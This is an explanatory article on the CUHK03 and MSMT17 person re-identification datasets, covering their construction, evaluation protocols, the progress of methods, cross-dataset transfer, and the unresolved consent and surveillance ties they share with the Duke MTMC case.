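# CUHK03 and MSMT17: person re-identification datasets and surveillance research

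## What is person re-identification, and how were CUHK03 and MSMT17 made?

Person re-identification (re-ID) is the task of finding images of the same person taken by different cameras, mostly from clothing and body appearance. Given one picture of a person, re-ID software ranks pictures from other cameras by how closely they resemble it. CUHK03 and MSMT17 are datasets of pedestrian images that researchers use to train and test this software. A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) published CUHK03 in 2014, and a team mostly at Peking University published MSMT17 in 2018. Researchers still use both. *Following the Clues* (2025) relied partly on CUHK03 for its experiments, and the supervised models in *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) were trained on MSMT17.

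### The task

Re-ID grew out of multi-camera tracking, or following people through video from several cameras. In *Person Re-identification*, Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann (2016) trace the term to a 2005 paper by three researchers at the University of Amsterdam, who wanted their tracker to recognise a person who had left the camera's view and later returned. Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann date re-ID as a separate problem to the following year, when another group matched people by visual appearance alone, using 44 people and three cameras.

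Pedestrians in surveillance video are often so small that nobody can make out their facial features, according to *Person Re-identification*, a book chapter by Wang and Zhao, two of the four creators of CUHK03. *Person Re-identification in the Wild* (2016) also treats unclear faces as the typical condition. Re-ID software therefore relies on clothes, build and belongings instead of face recognition. Wang and Zhao's examples include a backpack with tilted blue stripes, a red folder and a red bottle. A match links two sightings but doesn't name the person. In the datasets, too, an "identity" is just a number that all images of one person share.

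Because of this reliance on clothing, researchers usually assume, as Wang and Zhao write, that the sightings are close together in time, so that clothes and body shape change little. Even then the problem is hard, because tens of thousands of people may pass the cameras in a public area in a day, many of them dressed alike, and one person can look quite different from one camera to the next as the light, angle, pose and resolution change. Better networks have not removed the difficulty. *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (2026) still starts from the premise that appearance is ambiguous across cameras.

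Ye, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification*, divide the building of a re-ID system into five steps:

1. Somebody collects raw video from the cameras.
2. A detection program finds the people in each frame and draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each one. The contents of one box become one image.
3. Human annotators mark which boxes from different cameras show the same person.
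4. A neural network trains on the labelled images. It learns to turn an image into a list of numbers, so that two images of one person produce similar lists and images of two people produce dissimilar ones.
5. At search time the system computes such a list for the image to search for (the query) and for every image in the set to search (the gallery). It then sorts the gallery by similarity to the query.

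A re-ID network is tested on people who do not appear in its training data. Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann point out that this separates re-ID from ordinary image classification, where the training and test categories are the same. The network therefore has to learn how to tell whether any two pictures show the same person.

Most research concerns the last two steps and takes the boxes as given. It also usually assumes that the person in the query is somewhere in the gallery, which Ye and colleagues call the closed-world setting. CUHK03 and MSMT17 both use this setting. In a real search, the person may never have passed any of the cameras, but a system that only ranks images will still put someone at the top of the list.

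### How researchers score a ranking

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries whose top-ranked gallery image shows the right person. Rank-5 accuracy is the share with at least one correct image in the top five, and other cut-offs work the same way. Many re-ID papers plot these shares against the cut-off as a "cumulative matching characteristics" (CMC) curve.

All of these scores ignore everything after the first correct image. That does no harm when the gallery holds only one correct image per query, but it hides a lot when there are several. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Scalable Person Re-identification*, therefore proposed a second score for re-ID, mean average precision (mAP). Precision at rank *k* is the share of the top *k* images that show the right person. To get the average precision of one query, one takes the precision at each rank where a correct image stands and averages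 those values. If there are *m* correct images, at ranks $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_m$, then

$$AP = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{j}{r_j}$$

and mAP is the mean of AP over all queries. Both measures are still standard, for example in the *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Top-View RGB-Depth Camera (TVRID)* (2026).

In an example test with two queries, query A has correct images at ranks 1, 3 and 6. The precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so its average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3 = 72.2%. Query B has correct images at ranks 2 and 4, where the precision is 1/2 and 2/4, so its average precision is 50%. Only query A has a correct image in first place, so rank-1 accuracy is 50%. The mAP is the mean of the two average precisions, 61.1%.

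If a second system ranks query A's second and third correct images 30th and 60th instead, rank-1 accuracy stays at 50%, but mAP falls to about 44%. This system is just as useful to somebody who wants one good sighting, but much worse for somebody who wants every sighting.

When scoring a query, Zheng, Shen and colleagues disregard gallery images of the same person from the same camera, because these may have been taken moments apart and are easy to match. The score therefore measures only matching across cameras.

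### CUHK03

Li, Zhao and colleagues built CUHK03 to train a deep neural network for re-ID, because they found every existing dataset too small (*DeepReID*, 2014). VIPeR, a widely used test set, had 632 people with two images each. The group's earlier dataset, CUHK02, had 1,816 people, more than CUHK03, but only four images of each.

The images come from videos that six surveillance cameras recorded over months. Each person appears in two camera views that do not overlap, with an average of 4.8 images per view. Weather, the direction of the sun and shadows changed during the recording period, so the light varies even within a single camera's view. The cameras covered an open area where people walked in different directions, so the change in viewing angle between two cameras differed from one pedestrian to the next.

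CUHK03 also has two sets of bounding boxes, whereas earlier datasets had only hand-drawn ones, which fit the body closely. Li and colleagues supplied both hand-drawn boxes (the "labelled" version) and boxes from the Deformable Part Model, an automatic pedestrian detector of the time (the "detected" version). The detected boxes are often off-centre or cut off part of the body. The best of the older methods that Li and colleagues tested scored 14.2% rank-1 accuracy on the hand-drawn boxes and 11.7% on the detected ones. Even the detected version is easier than real conditions. Zheng, Shen and colleagues remark that its boxes are relatively good, whereas a detector in practice also returns many bad boxes and some that contain no person.

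Published figures for the size of CUHK03 differ. Li and colleagues report 13,164 images of 1,360 people, as does CUHK's dataset page. But Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with extra training data, 933 images of 107 people from four other camera views. Adding these gives 14,097 images of 1,467 people, and the released file contains all 1,467 people. *How to extract images from CUHK-03 Dataset* (2017), a programmer's guide, lists five groups in the file, of 843, 440, 77, 58 and 49 people. The first three add up to 1,360 and the last two to 107.

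The grouping also explains why sources give different numbers of cameras. According to the Chinese-language guide *行人重识别(ReID)*, each group comes from one pair of cameras. Three pairs account for the six cameras that Li and colleagues describe, and the other two account for the four extra views. Northeastern University's *Person Re-identification Datasets*, a widely used list, gives ten cameras for CUHK03, while *Looking Beyond Appearances* (2017) gives five, presumably a count of the pairs.

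The figure of about 28,000 counts both kinds of box. *Person Transfer GAN to Bridge Domain Gap for Person Re-Identification* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced MSMT17, gives 28,192 for CUHK03. That is exactly twice the 14,096 images reported in *Re-ranking Person Re-identification with k-reciprocal Encoding* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017). The figures in the original paper add up to 14,097, and the difference of one image is unexplained. Some papers combine figures that cover different amounts of the data. Ye and colleagues, for instance, list 1,467 people, the number in the whole file, with 13,164 images, the number in its larger part.

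Differences in protocol matter more than differences in size. A protocol is the set of rules for choosing the training and testing identities and computing the scores, and CUHK03 has two.

Under the original protocol, Li and colleagues trained on 1,160 people, used 100 more to choose their network's design, and tested on another 100. They repeated this over 20 random splits. In testing, the queries come from one camera view and the gallery from the other, with one randomly chosen image per person. According to CUHK's page, this draw is repeated 100 times and the results are averaged. Each query has one correct match among 100 candidates, so random guessing would score 1%. Many later users trained on everyone outside the test set, so the protocol is often written as "1,367/100".

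Zhong and colleagues introduced the second protocol in 2017. It has one fixed split, with 767 people for training and 700 for testing. For each test person, one random image from each camera becomes a query and the remaining images go into the gallery. Zhong and colleagues argued that this is closer to practical use, because each query has several correct images to find, and that researchers no longer have to train and test a model 20 times.

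The new test is also far harder. Zhong and colleagues ran the same methods under both protocols, using hand-drawn boxes. One method, which combines hand-designed colour and texture features with a learned measure of distance, scored 49.7% rank-1 accuracy on the old protocol and 14.8% on the new one. Under the new protocol, the system has to pick the right person out of 700 instead of 100, and it has fewer people to learn from. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributes, but the drop is so large that a CUHK03 score is close to meaningless without its protocol. Readers also need to know the type of box. Torchreid's *Datasets*, the documentation of a popular re-ID code library, lists the 767/700 split and detected boxes as the defaults, and users have to switch on the older split and its different scoring rule themselves.

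### MSMT17

The name MSMT17 comes from "Multi-Scene Multi-Time", and the dataset was a response to what Wei and colleagues saw as the weaknesses of its predecessors, CUHK03 included. Those had too few people and cameras. Most covered only an indoor or only an outdoor scene. Their footage generally spanned too short a time for the light to change much, and their boxes came from costly hand drawing or from detectors that were out of date by 2018. (The third complaint fits CUHK03 badly, given its months of video.)

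Wei and colleagues filmed MSMT17 with 15 cameras on a campus, 12 outdoors and 3 indoors. They chose four days with different weather within one month and took three hours of video per camera each day, one in the morning, one at noon and one in the afternoon, for a total of 180 hours. They detected pedestrians with Faster R-CNN, which is more accurate than the detector used for CUHK03. Three labellers then spent two months going through the boxes and assigning identities. The finished dataset has 126,441 boxes of 4,101 people, or about 31 per person. Wei and colleagues give no error rate for the labels, so the reference answers depend on the three labellers' judgement.

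*Person Re-ID in 2025* still describes MSMT17 as the largest re-ID dataset. It has the most images of the 11 image datasets that Ye and colleagues tabulate, but they list more people for Airport, a 2017 dataset with 9,651 identities and 39,902 images.

MSMT17 has a single protocol, and an unusual one. Earlier datasets tended to divide their people about equally between training and testing. Wei and colleagues gave only a quarter of theirs to training:

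| Part of MSMT17 | People | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,041 | 32,621 |
| Testing | 3,060 | 93,820 |
| of which queries | | 11,659 |
| of which gallery | | 82,161 |

They kept the training set small because labelling is expensive. Anyone who installs re-ID on a new set of cameras has to pay people to label images from those cameras, so labelled data will be scarce, and a small training set should push researchers towards methods that need less of it. The large test set also makes the search demanding. The gallery holds about 27 images per test person on average, so mAP depends on how a method ranks many correct matches beyond the first.

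### Where the cameras stood

The published descriptions give little detail about where the filming took place. Li and colleagues mention only an "open area". Later, Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann placed CUHK03 on a university campus, and Zhong and colleagues specified CUHK's campus. That is plausible for a dataset made at CUHK, but the original paper does not confirm it. Wei and colleagues classify CUHK03 as an indoor dataset, which is hard to reconcile with its makers' account of weather, sun and shadows.

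Wei and colleagues do not name the campus where MSMT17 was filmed, but it is on record elsewhere. It is less clear what kind of cameras were used. Wei and colleagues describe a 15-camera network "deployed" on the campus, which a reader could easily take to mean the university's security cameras. According to the web page of the *NTU Outdoor Dataset*, the MSMT17 cameras were not surveillance cameras, but stood on tripods and filmed people almost horizontally. The page gives no source for this claim, and it promotes a rival dataset filmed from lamp posts. Northeastern University's list gives the claim some indirect support by describing the viewpoint in MSMT17 as similar to that of Market-1501, whose makers set up six cameras in front of a campus supermarket.

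If MSMT17 was filmed with cameras on tripods, it contains few of the steep downward views that ceiling and lamp-post cameras produce, so a good score on it is weaker evidence that a system will work with those cameras. It would also mean the researchers brought in equipment to film passers-by, which affects what those people could have known about the recording.

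## How did methods improve on the two datasets, and do the gains hold on other cameras?

In 2014, the first network trained on CUHK03 ranked the right person first in about 20% of searches. By July 2026, published scores on both CUHK03 and MSMT17 had passed 90%, on harder tests. But these scores come from models trained and tested on the same cameras. Models lose much of their accuracy when they are trained on one dataset and tested on another. Adapting a model to unlabelled images from the new cameras before testing can recover a good part of the loss.

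### The filter pairing network of 2014

Li and colleagues published CUHK03 together with the filter pairing neural network (FPNN), to their knowledge the first use of deep learning for re-ID. FPNN takes two images from different camera views and computes the probability that they show the same person, in six steps:

1. **Paired filters.** A filter is a small grid of learned weights that responds strongly to one visual feature, such as the colour blue. FPNN has 64 pairs of filters. One filter of each pair scans the first image and its partner scans the second. A blue jacket may look darker in one camera than in the other, so the two partners learn different versions of the same feature. The network then keeps only the strongest response in each cell of a grid with 20 rows and 9 columns, so that small shifts in position matter less.
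2. **Patch matching.** The network compares each cell, or patch, with the nine patches in the same horizontal stripe of the other image. It does so by multiplying their filter responses: $S^k_i(j,j') = f^k_{ij}\,g^k_{ij'}$, where $f$ and $g$ are the responses of filter pair $k$ in stripe $i$, at column $j$ of the first image and column $j'$ of the second. The product is large only if both patches show the feature. A blue bag in column 3 of one image and column 6 of the other produces a high value at position (3, 6) of a 9-by-9 table.
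3. **Maxout grouping.** The network sorts the 64 filter pairs into 16 groups of four and passes on only the highest value in each group. Red clothes can change colour in several ways between cameras, and the four pairs in a group can each specialise in one of them.
4. **Body-part displacement.** A second set of filters scans the tables for patterns that span neighbouring patches. These patterns show how far a whole body part has moved sideways between the two images.
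5. **Pose and viewpoint.** A layer of 128 units combines the displacements of all the parts. Two changes of pose may move the upper body in the same way, for example, but the legs differently.
6. **Same or different.** The last layer turns the result into a probability for each of the two answers.

FPNN reached 20.65% rank-1 accuracy on hand-drawn boxes and 19.89% on detected ones. The best earlier method, KISSME, which learns a measure of distance between hand-designed features, reached 14.2% and 11.7%. FPNN's accuracy also fell less than KISSME's on the detected boxes, which are less accurate (0.76 percentage points against 2.47). This is consistent with FPNN's design, which is meant to tolerate shifted body parts.

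The network's design accounts for only part of this gain. Li and colleagues kept retraining the network on the pairs of different people it most often mistook for matches, and this alone raised the score on detected boxes from 15.66% to 19.89%. The amount of data also mattered. On the group's older CUHK01 dataset, which has about 3,000 matching training pairs instead of 26,000, FPNN scored 27.87%, below KISSME's 29.40%.

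### Scores from 2018 to 2026

Wei and colleagues set the baseline scores on MSMT17 by testing three existing networks. The best was GLAD, which they had helped develop. It locates three coarse body regions and computes features for each region and for the whole image. GLAD reached 34.0% mAP and 61.4% rank-1 accuracy on MSMT17, compared with 73.9% mAP on Market-1501. MSMT17 was clearly harder, though part of the drop may reflect its gallery, which is about five times as large.

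The table shows some of the later steps. All its CUHK03 scores follow the new protocol.

| Method | Main change | CUHK03, mAP / rank-1 | MSMT17, mAP / rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLAD (2017) | Features for body regions | – | 34.0 / 61.4 |
| MGN (2018) | Stronger part-based features | 70.5 / 71.2 | 63.7 / 85.1 |
| MGN with new pretraining (2022) | 10.7 million images of people | 80.4 / 80.9 | 68.0 / 86.0 |
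| CLIP-ReID (2023) | Transformer pretrained on captioned images | 81.6 / 80.9 | 73.4 / 88.7 |
| ReID-R (April 2026) | Language model re-orders the top five | 85.6 / 87.7 | 69.3 / 86.8 |
| ANFI (July 2026) | Use of other gallery images | 90.7 / 91.3 | 82.9 / 90.3 |

MGN, like GLAD, combines features of the whole body with features of its parts. Its scores here come from *Large-Scale Pre-training for Person Re-identification with Noisy Labels*, which reports the results of a later re-implementation that outperforms the original. Part of the jump from GLAD to MGN therefore comes from some years of improvement in training practice.

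Fu and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence on pretraining, a first round of training on other data. They ran tracking software on street-view videos from the internet and treated each tracked figure as one person, which gave them 10.7 million roughly labelled images without human labelling. Pretraining the same MGN network on these images instead of ImageNet, a collection of general photographs, raised mAP by 9.9 points on CUHK03 and 4.3 points on MSMT17. The benefit was larger when labels were scarce. With only a tenth of the training images per person on MSMT17, mAP rose from 14.7% with ImageNet pretraining to 24.5% with the new data.

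Transformers, which can directly relate distant parts of an image, came into wide use at about the same time. Their contribution is harder to measure because papers usually changed the pretraining as well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *ANFI* that TransReID, an early transformer for re-ID, scores 75.4% mAP on CUHK03. *Person Re-ID in 2025* notes that TransReID also takes the camera's number as an input. This can help on familiar cameras, but the network hasn't been trained on a new camera's number.

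CLIP-ReID takes CLIP, a model trained to match about 400 million images with their captions, and trains it further on labelled re-ID images. *Thinking Before Matching* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReID-R, which uses a vision-language model that writes out a comparison of two images before deciding whether they match. Running such a model on a whole gallery is impractical, so an ordinary retrieval network first picks five candidates and the language model only re-orders those. With this setup, the same language model reaches 85.6% rank-1 accuracy on CUHK03 without any re-ID training, and the paper's training adds 2.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another general model, scored lower, at 77.6%, and in one example it used the colour of a bicycle as evidence of the rider's identity.

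ANFI has the highest scores in the table, but it uses more information than most of the other methods. It adjusts the features of each image according to the most similar images in the gallery, moving them closer to likely matches and away from likely mistakes. Re-ranking methods, which reorder a finished list by comparing neighbours, also use this information. Li, Lu and colleagues applied several methods to identical CLIP-ReID features on MSMT17. Without gallery information, mAP is 73.4%. The 2017 re-ranking method by Zhong and colleagues raises it to 84.1%, and ANFI raises it to 86.5%. A method older than MSMT17 can therefore provide most of ANFI's apparent advance over CLIP-ReID.

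This kind of gain also depends on having many images of each person. On Market-1501, the 2017 method raises mAP by 4.8 points under the usual protocol but lowers it by 0.1 points when the gallery holds about one image per person. ANFI's gain falls from 5.4 points to 0.9. Neither method is likely to help much in a search for someone who passed the cameras only once.

### Why old and new CUHK03 scores do not mix

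Comparing scores from different CUHK03 protocols can reverse the ranking of two methods. FPNN scored 20.65% under the old protocol. The hand-designed method scored 49.7% under the same protocol, more than twice as high, but its score fell to 14.8% when Zhong and colleagues changed the protocol. It therefore looks worse than FPNN if only the lower figure is used.

FPNN scored 20.65% on the old test and ANFI scored 91.3% on the new one, so the difference between their scores doesn't accurately measure twelve years of progress. The real improvement is probably larger, since FPNN would almost certainly have scored lower on the new test.

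### The domain gap

The domain gap is the loss of accuracy when a model trained on one dataset is tested on another. Wei and colleagues measured it with GoogLeNet, a standard image network. Trained on CUHK03, it reached only 2.0% rank-1 accuracy on PRID, a small dataset with 200 test people and two cameras, where guessing would give 0.5%. On MSMT17, GoogLeNet scored 47.6% when trained on MSMT17 images and 2.8% when trained on CUHK03. They list lighting, resolution, season, background and the race of the people filmed as possible causes.

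Their remedy was the Person Transfer Generative Adversarial Network (PTGAN), which redraws the images of a labelled dataset A in the style of an unlabelled dataset B. A re-ID network can then train on the redrawn images with the old identity labels. PTGAN learns by minimising a loss with two parts:

$$L_{PTGAN} = L_{Style} + \lambda_1 L_{ID}$$

The style loss comes from CycleGAN, a method for translating images between styles. One network, $G$, redraws images from A in the style of B, and another, $\bar{G}$, does the reverse. Two other networks are trained to distinguish redrawn images from real ones, and the loss is lower when they fail. The loss also penalizes differences between an original image and the result of translating it to the other style and back.

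Style loss alone might change a person's clothes, and then the old label would no longer be reliable. The identity loss guards against this:

$$L_{ID} = \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\lVert (G(a)-a)\odot M(a)\rVert_2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{b}\left[\lVert (\bar{G}(b)-b)\odot M(b)\rVert_2\right]$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are images from the two datasets, and $M$ is a mask that marks the person's pixels. Multiplying by the mask ($\odot$) removes the background from the calculation, so PTGAN is penalized for any change to the person but not for replacing a lawn with a road. The weight $\lambda_1$, which Wei and colleagues set to 10, controls how strictly PTGAN preserves the person's appearance.

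Redrawing CUHK03 images in the style of PRID's first camera raised rank-1 accuracy on PRID from 2.0% to 18.0%, and training on versions for both cameras raised it to 37.5%. Using both versions gives the network two copies of each training image with the same label but different styles, which may teach it to ignore the differences between the cameras.

MSMT17 proved much harder. Redrawn CUHK03 images raised rank-1 accuracy only from 2.8% to 6.5%, and redrawn Market-1501 images from 3.4% to 10.2%. Wei and colleagues used a single translation for all 15 cameras because one per camera would have required a lot of resources, and they acknowledge that this was not the best choice. In their tests, about 16,500 redrawn images from DukeMTMC-reID, a dataset filmed at Duke University, gave 11.8% rank-1 accuracy, while 2,602 labelled images from MSMT17 gave 11.5%, so by that estimate one labelled image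 from MSMT17's cameras was worth about six redrawn ones.

Later methods adapt the model instead of the images. In *Confidence-Guided Pseudo-Label Refinement for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Person Re-Identification* (2026), Iqbal, Ali and colleagues train a network on one dataset, then group unlabelled images from the new cameras by similarity. They train the network on these groups as if each were one person, and repeat the grouping and training for 50 rounds. Training on wrong groups can reinforce the errors, so the method keeps the labels it rates as reliable, moves some images to a better-supported group and leaves the remaining doubtful images unlabelled.

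| Training data → test data | Rank-1 without adaptation | Rank-1 after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 → MSMT17 | 38.6% | 76.4% |
| Market-1501 → CUHK03 | 37.2% | 67.3% |
| MSMT17 → Market-1501 | 72.8% | 95.1% |

Even without adaptation, these networks transfer far better than GoogLeNet did in 2018, when training on Market-1501 gave 3.4% on MSMT17. After adaptation, the result on Market-1501 is 95.1%, the same as Fu and colleagues list for MGN trained with labelled Market-1501 images. The results on MSMT17 and CUHK03 remain well below those of methods trained with labels from the same cameras. Adaptation doesn't require labels from the new site, but it does require a large collection of footage from there before the system works well.

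### One model on nine datasets

*Person Re-ID in 2025*, which appeared in January 2026, is the broadest recent test of transfer, comparing 11 models on 9 datasets. Its most informative results are for a CLIP-ReID model trained on MSMT17. The next table compares them with the scores that Li, Lu and colleagues list for CLIP-ReID when the training and test images come from the same dataset.

| Test dataset | mAP, trained on MSMT17 | mAP, trained on the test dataset's own training images |
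|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | 66.2% | 73.4% |
| Market-1501 | 50.6% | 89.6% |
| CUHK03 | 39.8% | 81.6% |

The two columns come from different experiments, and the seven-point difference on MSMT17 shows that their set-ups differed. This difference in set-up is unlikely to explain losses of 39 points on Market-1501 and 42 on CUHK03. Both are campus datasets, so one might have expected the model to transfer fairly easily.

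Results on the other datasets vary widely. The model scored 58.3% mAP on DukeMTMC-reID and 38.6% on GRID, which comes from an underground station, but only 13.9% on IUSReID, a benchmark of people in modest attire. It did worst on CelebReID, a set of celebrity photographs, with 7.9%. These figures do not isolate the domain gap, because the datasets also differ in difficulty.

OSNet, a small network, drops even more steeply, from 83.6% mAP on Market-1501 to 3.4% on MSMT17. The caption of the results table lists MSMT17 as the training set for supervised models, but the scores and the discussion only make sense if OSNet was trained on Market-1501.

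*Person Re-ID in 2025* also credits general-purpose encoders trained on captioned images with "surprising robustness" across datasets. The evidence for this is thin. The best of them, SigLIP2, beats CLIP-ReID on CelebReID with 15.3% mAP, but the paper suggests that SigLIP2's web training data probably included the same celebrities. SigLIP2 scores below 6% on MSMT17 and CUHK03. The paper's conclusion also says that SigLIP2 beats supervised models on another dataset, LasT, but in the results table CLIP-ReID scores higher there, 16.3% to 14.0%.

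A rank-1 accuracy of 90% on MSMT17 is good evidence that a method can learn to match people across the dataset's 15 cameras, given labelled images of about a thousand people from the same cameras, but weak evidence that it would work in an airport or a shopping street. An operator would have to test the system on footage from the site itself, including searches for people who never appear in that footage.

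### Gains that come from the scoring rules

Some improvements may not even reflect better matching on the original cameras. *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking*, from November 2026, examines methods that use each image's camera and time to correct the ranking. This approach is reasonable because a person who leaves one camera's view often appears at a neighbouring camera soon afterwards.

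Market-1501's scoring, however, ignores images of the right person from the query's own camera but keeps that camera's images of other people in the gallery. Every image from the query's camera that still counts is therefore a wrong answer. A method can raise its score by ranking all of that camera's images lower, without learning anything about people or their movements.

The study started from an existing program that raised mAP by 2.30 points over a strong baseline of 86.2%. Penalizing images from the query's camera alone raised mAP by 2.19 points, so nearly all of the program's gain came from the scoring rule. A better-designed method, which compares how common a time gap is among true matches with how common it is among all pairs, added 3.43 points on top of the penalty. This extra gain vanished when the researchers shuffled the time stamps used to build the statistics, which is good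 evidence that it came from real timing information.

The real gain also varied between queries. Without the penalty, the better method added 13.0 points for queries whose correct matches all came from the same video sequence as the query, but lost 0.5 points when none did. Information about time helped to find people again shortly after the first sighting, but slightly hindered finding them later.

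The study covers only Market-1501 and lists MSMT17 as a next step. The shortcut cannot work under CUHK03's old protocol, where the whole gallery comes from the other camera view. It could work wherever a protocol mixes the views and applies the same exclusion rule, but the Market-1501 figures are not enough to estimate the size of the effect on MSMT17 or the newer CUHK03 test.

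## Were the people filmed asked, and how is the research tied to surveillance?

There is no published evidence that anyone asked the more than 5,500 people in CUHK03 and MSMT17 for permission. Both dataset papers name surveillance as an application, and one of the CUHK03 authors co-founded SenseTime, a company that sells to the Chinese police. Nobody has shown publicly that either dataset was used to build a deployed product. The fullest account of where campus footage can end up is about another dataset, Duke MTMC, which Duke University took offline in 2019.

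### The consent record

The papers on CUHK03 and MSMT17 describe the cameras and recording periods, but neither mentions consent, notices at the filming sites or an ethics review. The researchers may still have put up signs or obtained a university board's approval and left this out of a short technical paper. Even a mention of approval would not show that they had kept to its terms. At Duke, a review board had approved the project, but the researchers then filmed in a different kind of place and shared the data more widely than the board had allowed.

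Li and colleagues write that they provide CUHK03's original video frames as well as the cropped images, so that others can try their own pedestrian detectors. A full frame can show where a person was and who was nearby, so the dataset may expose more about people than the cropped images alone would.

The law at the time probably does not settle the question. Hong Kong has had a general privacy law, the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, since the 1990s. But in 2000 its Court of Appeal ruled that the magazine *Eastweek* had not collected a woman's personal data by photographing her in the street, because it neither knew nor wanted to know who she was. Researchers who label people with numbers might rely on the same reasoning, although unlike the magazine they set out to collect many images of each person. Mainland China's general law on personal information took effect only in November 2021,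 more than three years after the MSMT17 paper.

### Aims, money and people

The strongest link to surveillance is what the researchers wrote. Li and colleagues introduce re-ID as a task with "important applications in video surveillance" and list tracking people across cameras, detecting events with several cameras and retrieving images of pedestrians. Wei and colleagues cite "security and surveillance". They also judged earlier datasets against real surveillance video and set out to simulate real conditions, so they meant their dataset to resemble such footage.

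Funding is weaker evidence of a tie to surveillance. Li and colleagues credit three grants from Hong Kong's Research Grants Council, which funds academic research in general. Wei and colleagues credit four grants from China's national science foundation and a state programme for young researchers. Wei's co-author Qi Tian, of the University of Texas at San Antonio, also had a grant from the US Army Research Office and gifts from Blippar and NEC's American laboratories. Murgia (2019) reported in *Who's using your face?*, for the Financial Times, that NEC supplies software to law enforcement agencies in the US, the UK and India. An army grant to one co-author doesn't make MSMT17 an army project, and the acknowledgments don't show who paid for the filming.

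The closest personal link to the surveillance industry is through Xiaogang Wang, the last-named author on the CUHK03 paper, who co-founded SenseTime later in 2014. According to Murgia, SenseTime sells facial-recognition products to the Chinese police, and until 2019 it held 51% of a security joint venture in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained Muslim Uighurs and kept them under mass surveillance. The US Commerce Department put SenseTime on its trade blacklist in October 2019, and the Treasury barred Americans from investing in it in December 2021. Wang's career is good evidence that expertise from the CUHK group reached a surveillance supplier, but it doesn't show that the company used the CUHK03 images.

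Researchers with defence ties still use both datasets. *SCORE* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains one re-ID model on a series of datasets, including CUHK03 and MSMT17, to recognise people whether or not they have changed clothes. Three of the seven authors work at an academy of CASIC, a state-owned Chinese missile manufacturer. The paper documents research use and doesn't describe a CASIC product.

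There is no evidence of deployment. *Imagining machine vision* describes a promotional video in which the Chinese company CloudWalk advertises re-ID, but the description doesn't mention training data. Companies rarely have a reason to publish such details. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the research literature leaves out classified and unpublished industry work, so a lack of published examples is weak evidence against deployment.

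A supplier that trained only on CUHK03 or MSMT17 would get poor results because of the domain gap. The datasets are more likely to have helped surveillance companies indirectly, by letting researchers find out which methods work. Companies could then use those methods to train models on their own footage. Such help is hard to trace because the finished system need not contain anything learned from the original images.

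### From conference papers to patents

In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues looked for such indirect contributions across the whole field. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The papers that introduced CUHK03 and MSMT17 both appeared at this conference.

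The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, according to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025). The US and China produced by far the most. 404 Media's *How the surveillance AI pipeline literally objectifies human beings*, an article on an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers annotated a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents by hand. In that sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people.

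These numbers support a close connection between academic computer vision and surveillance. But the fivefold rise is a count of papers, and the conference itself grew enormously over those decades. "Data about people" is also a broader category than surveillance, since it includes the data a program extracts to help a driverless car avoid pedestrians. And a patent may describe a use that its holder never built. The study is strong evidence about the direction of the field, but its totals don't show whether any patent draws on CUHK03 or MSMT17.

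Kalluri and colleagues also found that papers often call people "objects", which can obscure what the technology is for. The same habit appears in the public defence of Duke MTMC.

### The Duke MTMC case

On one day in March 2014, researchers at Duke University filmed about 2,000 people with eight cameras around the university chapel. They recorded between lectures, when many students would be walking past. Each camera ran for 85 minutes, and the US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the study, according to *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces*, an investigation by the student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle. The computer scientist Carlo Tomasi and his colleagues published the footage in 2016 as a test for multi-camera tracking, and anyone could download it from a public website. Researchers use an extension of this dataset, DukeMTMC-reID, to compare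 many of the same re-ID methods they test on CUHK03 and MSMT17.

Adam Harvey, an American researcher and privacy activist in Berlin, traced where the footage went by searching for papers that cited the dataset. He did this through a project first called MegaPixels and now Exposing.ai. He and his collaborators then read each paper to check whether the work would have required downloading the data (Harvey, 2021, *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"*). They left out papers that mentioned a dataset only in passing or used a model someone else had trained on it. They took each user's location from the affiliation listed in the paper.

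*Duke MTMC Dataset*, Harvey's page on the case, describes an analysis of more than 100 papers. The Chronicle gives higher figures from the same project: 143 verified citations from China, or 47.8% of the total, and 57 from the US. That implies about 300 citations worldwide. The page's tables name these users, among others:

| Type of organisation | Users or funders of research with Duke MTMC |
|---|---|
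| Chinese companies | SenseTime, SenseNets, Hikvision, Megvii, CloudWalk |
| Chinese military universities | National University of Defense Technology, Army Engineering University |
| US agencies | Department of Homeland Security, IARPA (which funds research for the intelligence services) |
| Other companies | IBM, Microsoft, Vision Semantics |

Some of these users worked on the same research. One 2018 paper appears twice in Harvey's tables, once under CloudWalk and once under IARPA and IBM. Another paper, by researchers at SenseNets and SenseTime, used the footage in re-ID experiments and listed suspect tracking as an application. Harvey says the US Commerce Department put several of the Chinese users on its trade blacklist.

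The tracing shows convincingly that surveillance companies and military researchers experimented with footage of Duke students, but not what they built afterwards. Duke's vice president for public affairs, Michael Schoenfeld, told the Chronicle that the university had no way of knowing how people who downloaded the data had used it. Harvey writes that Chinese companies had the same technical reasons for using the dataset as users in the US and Europe, and that all of this research matched the dataset's stated purpose of advancing multi-camera tracking.

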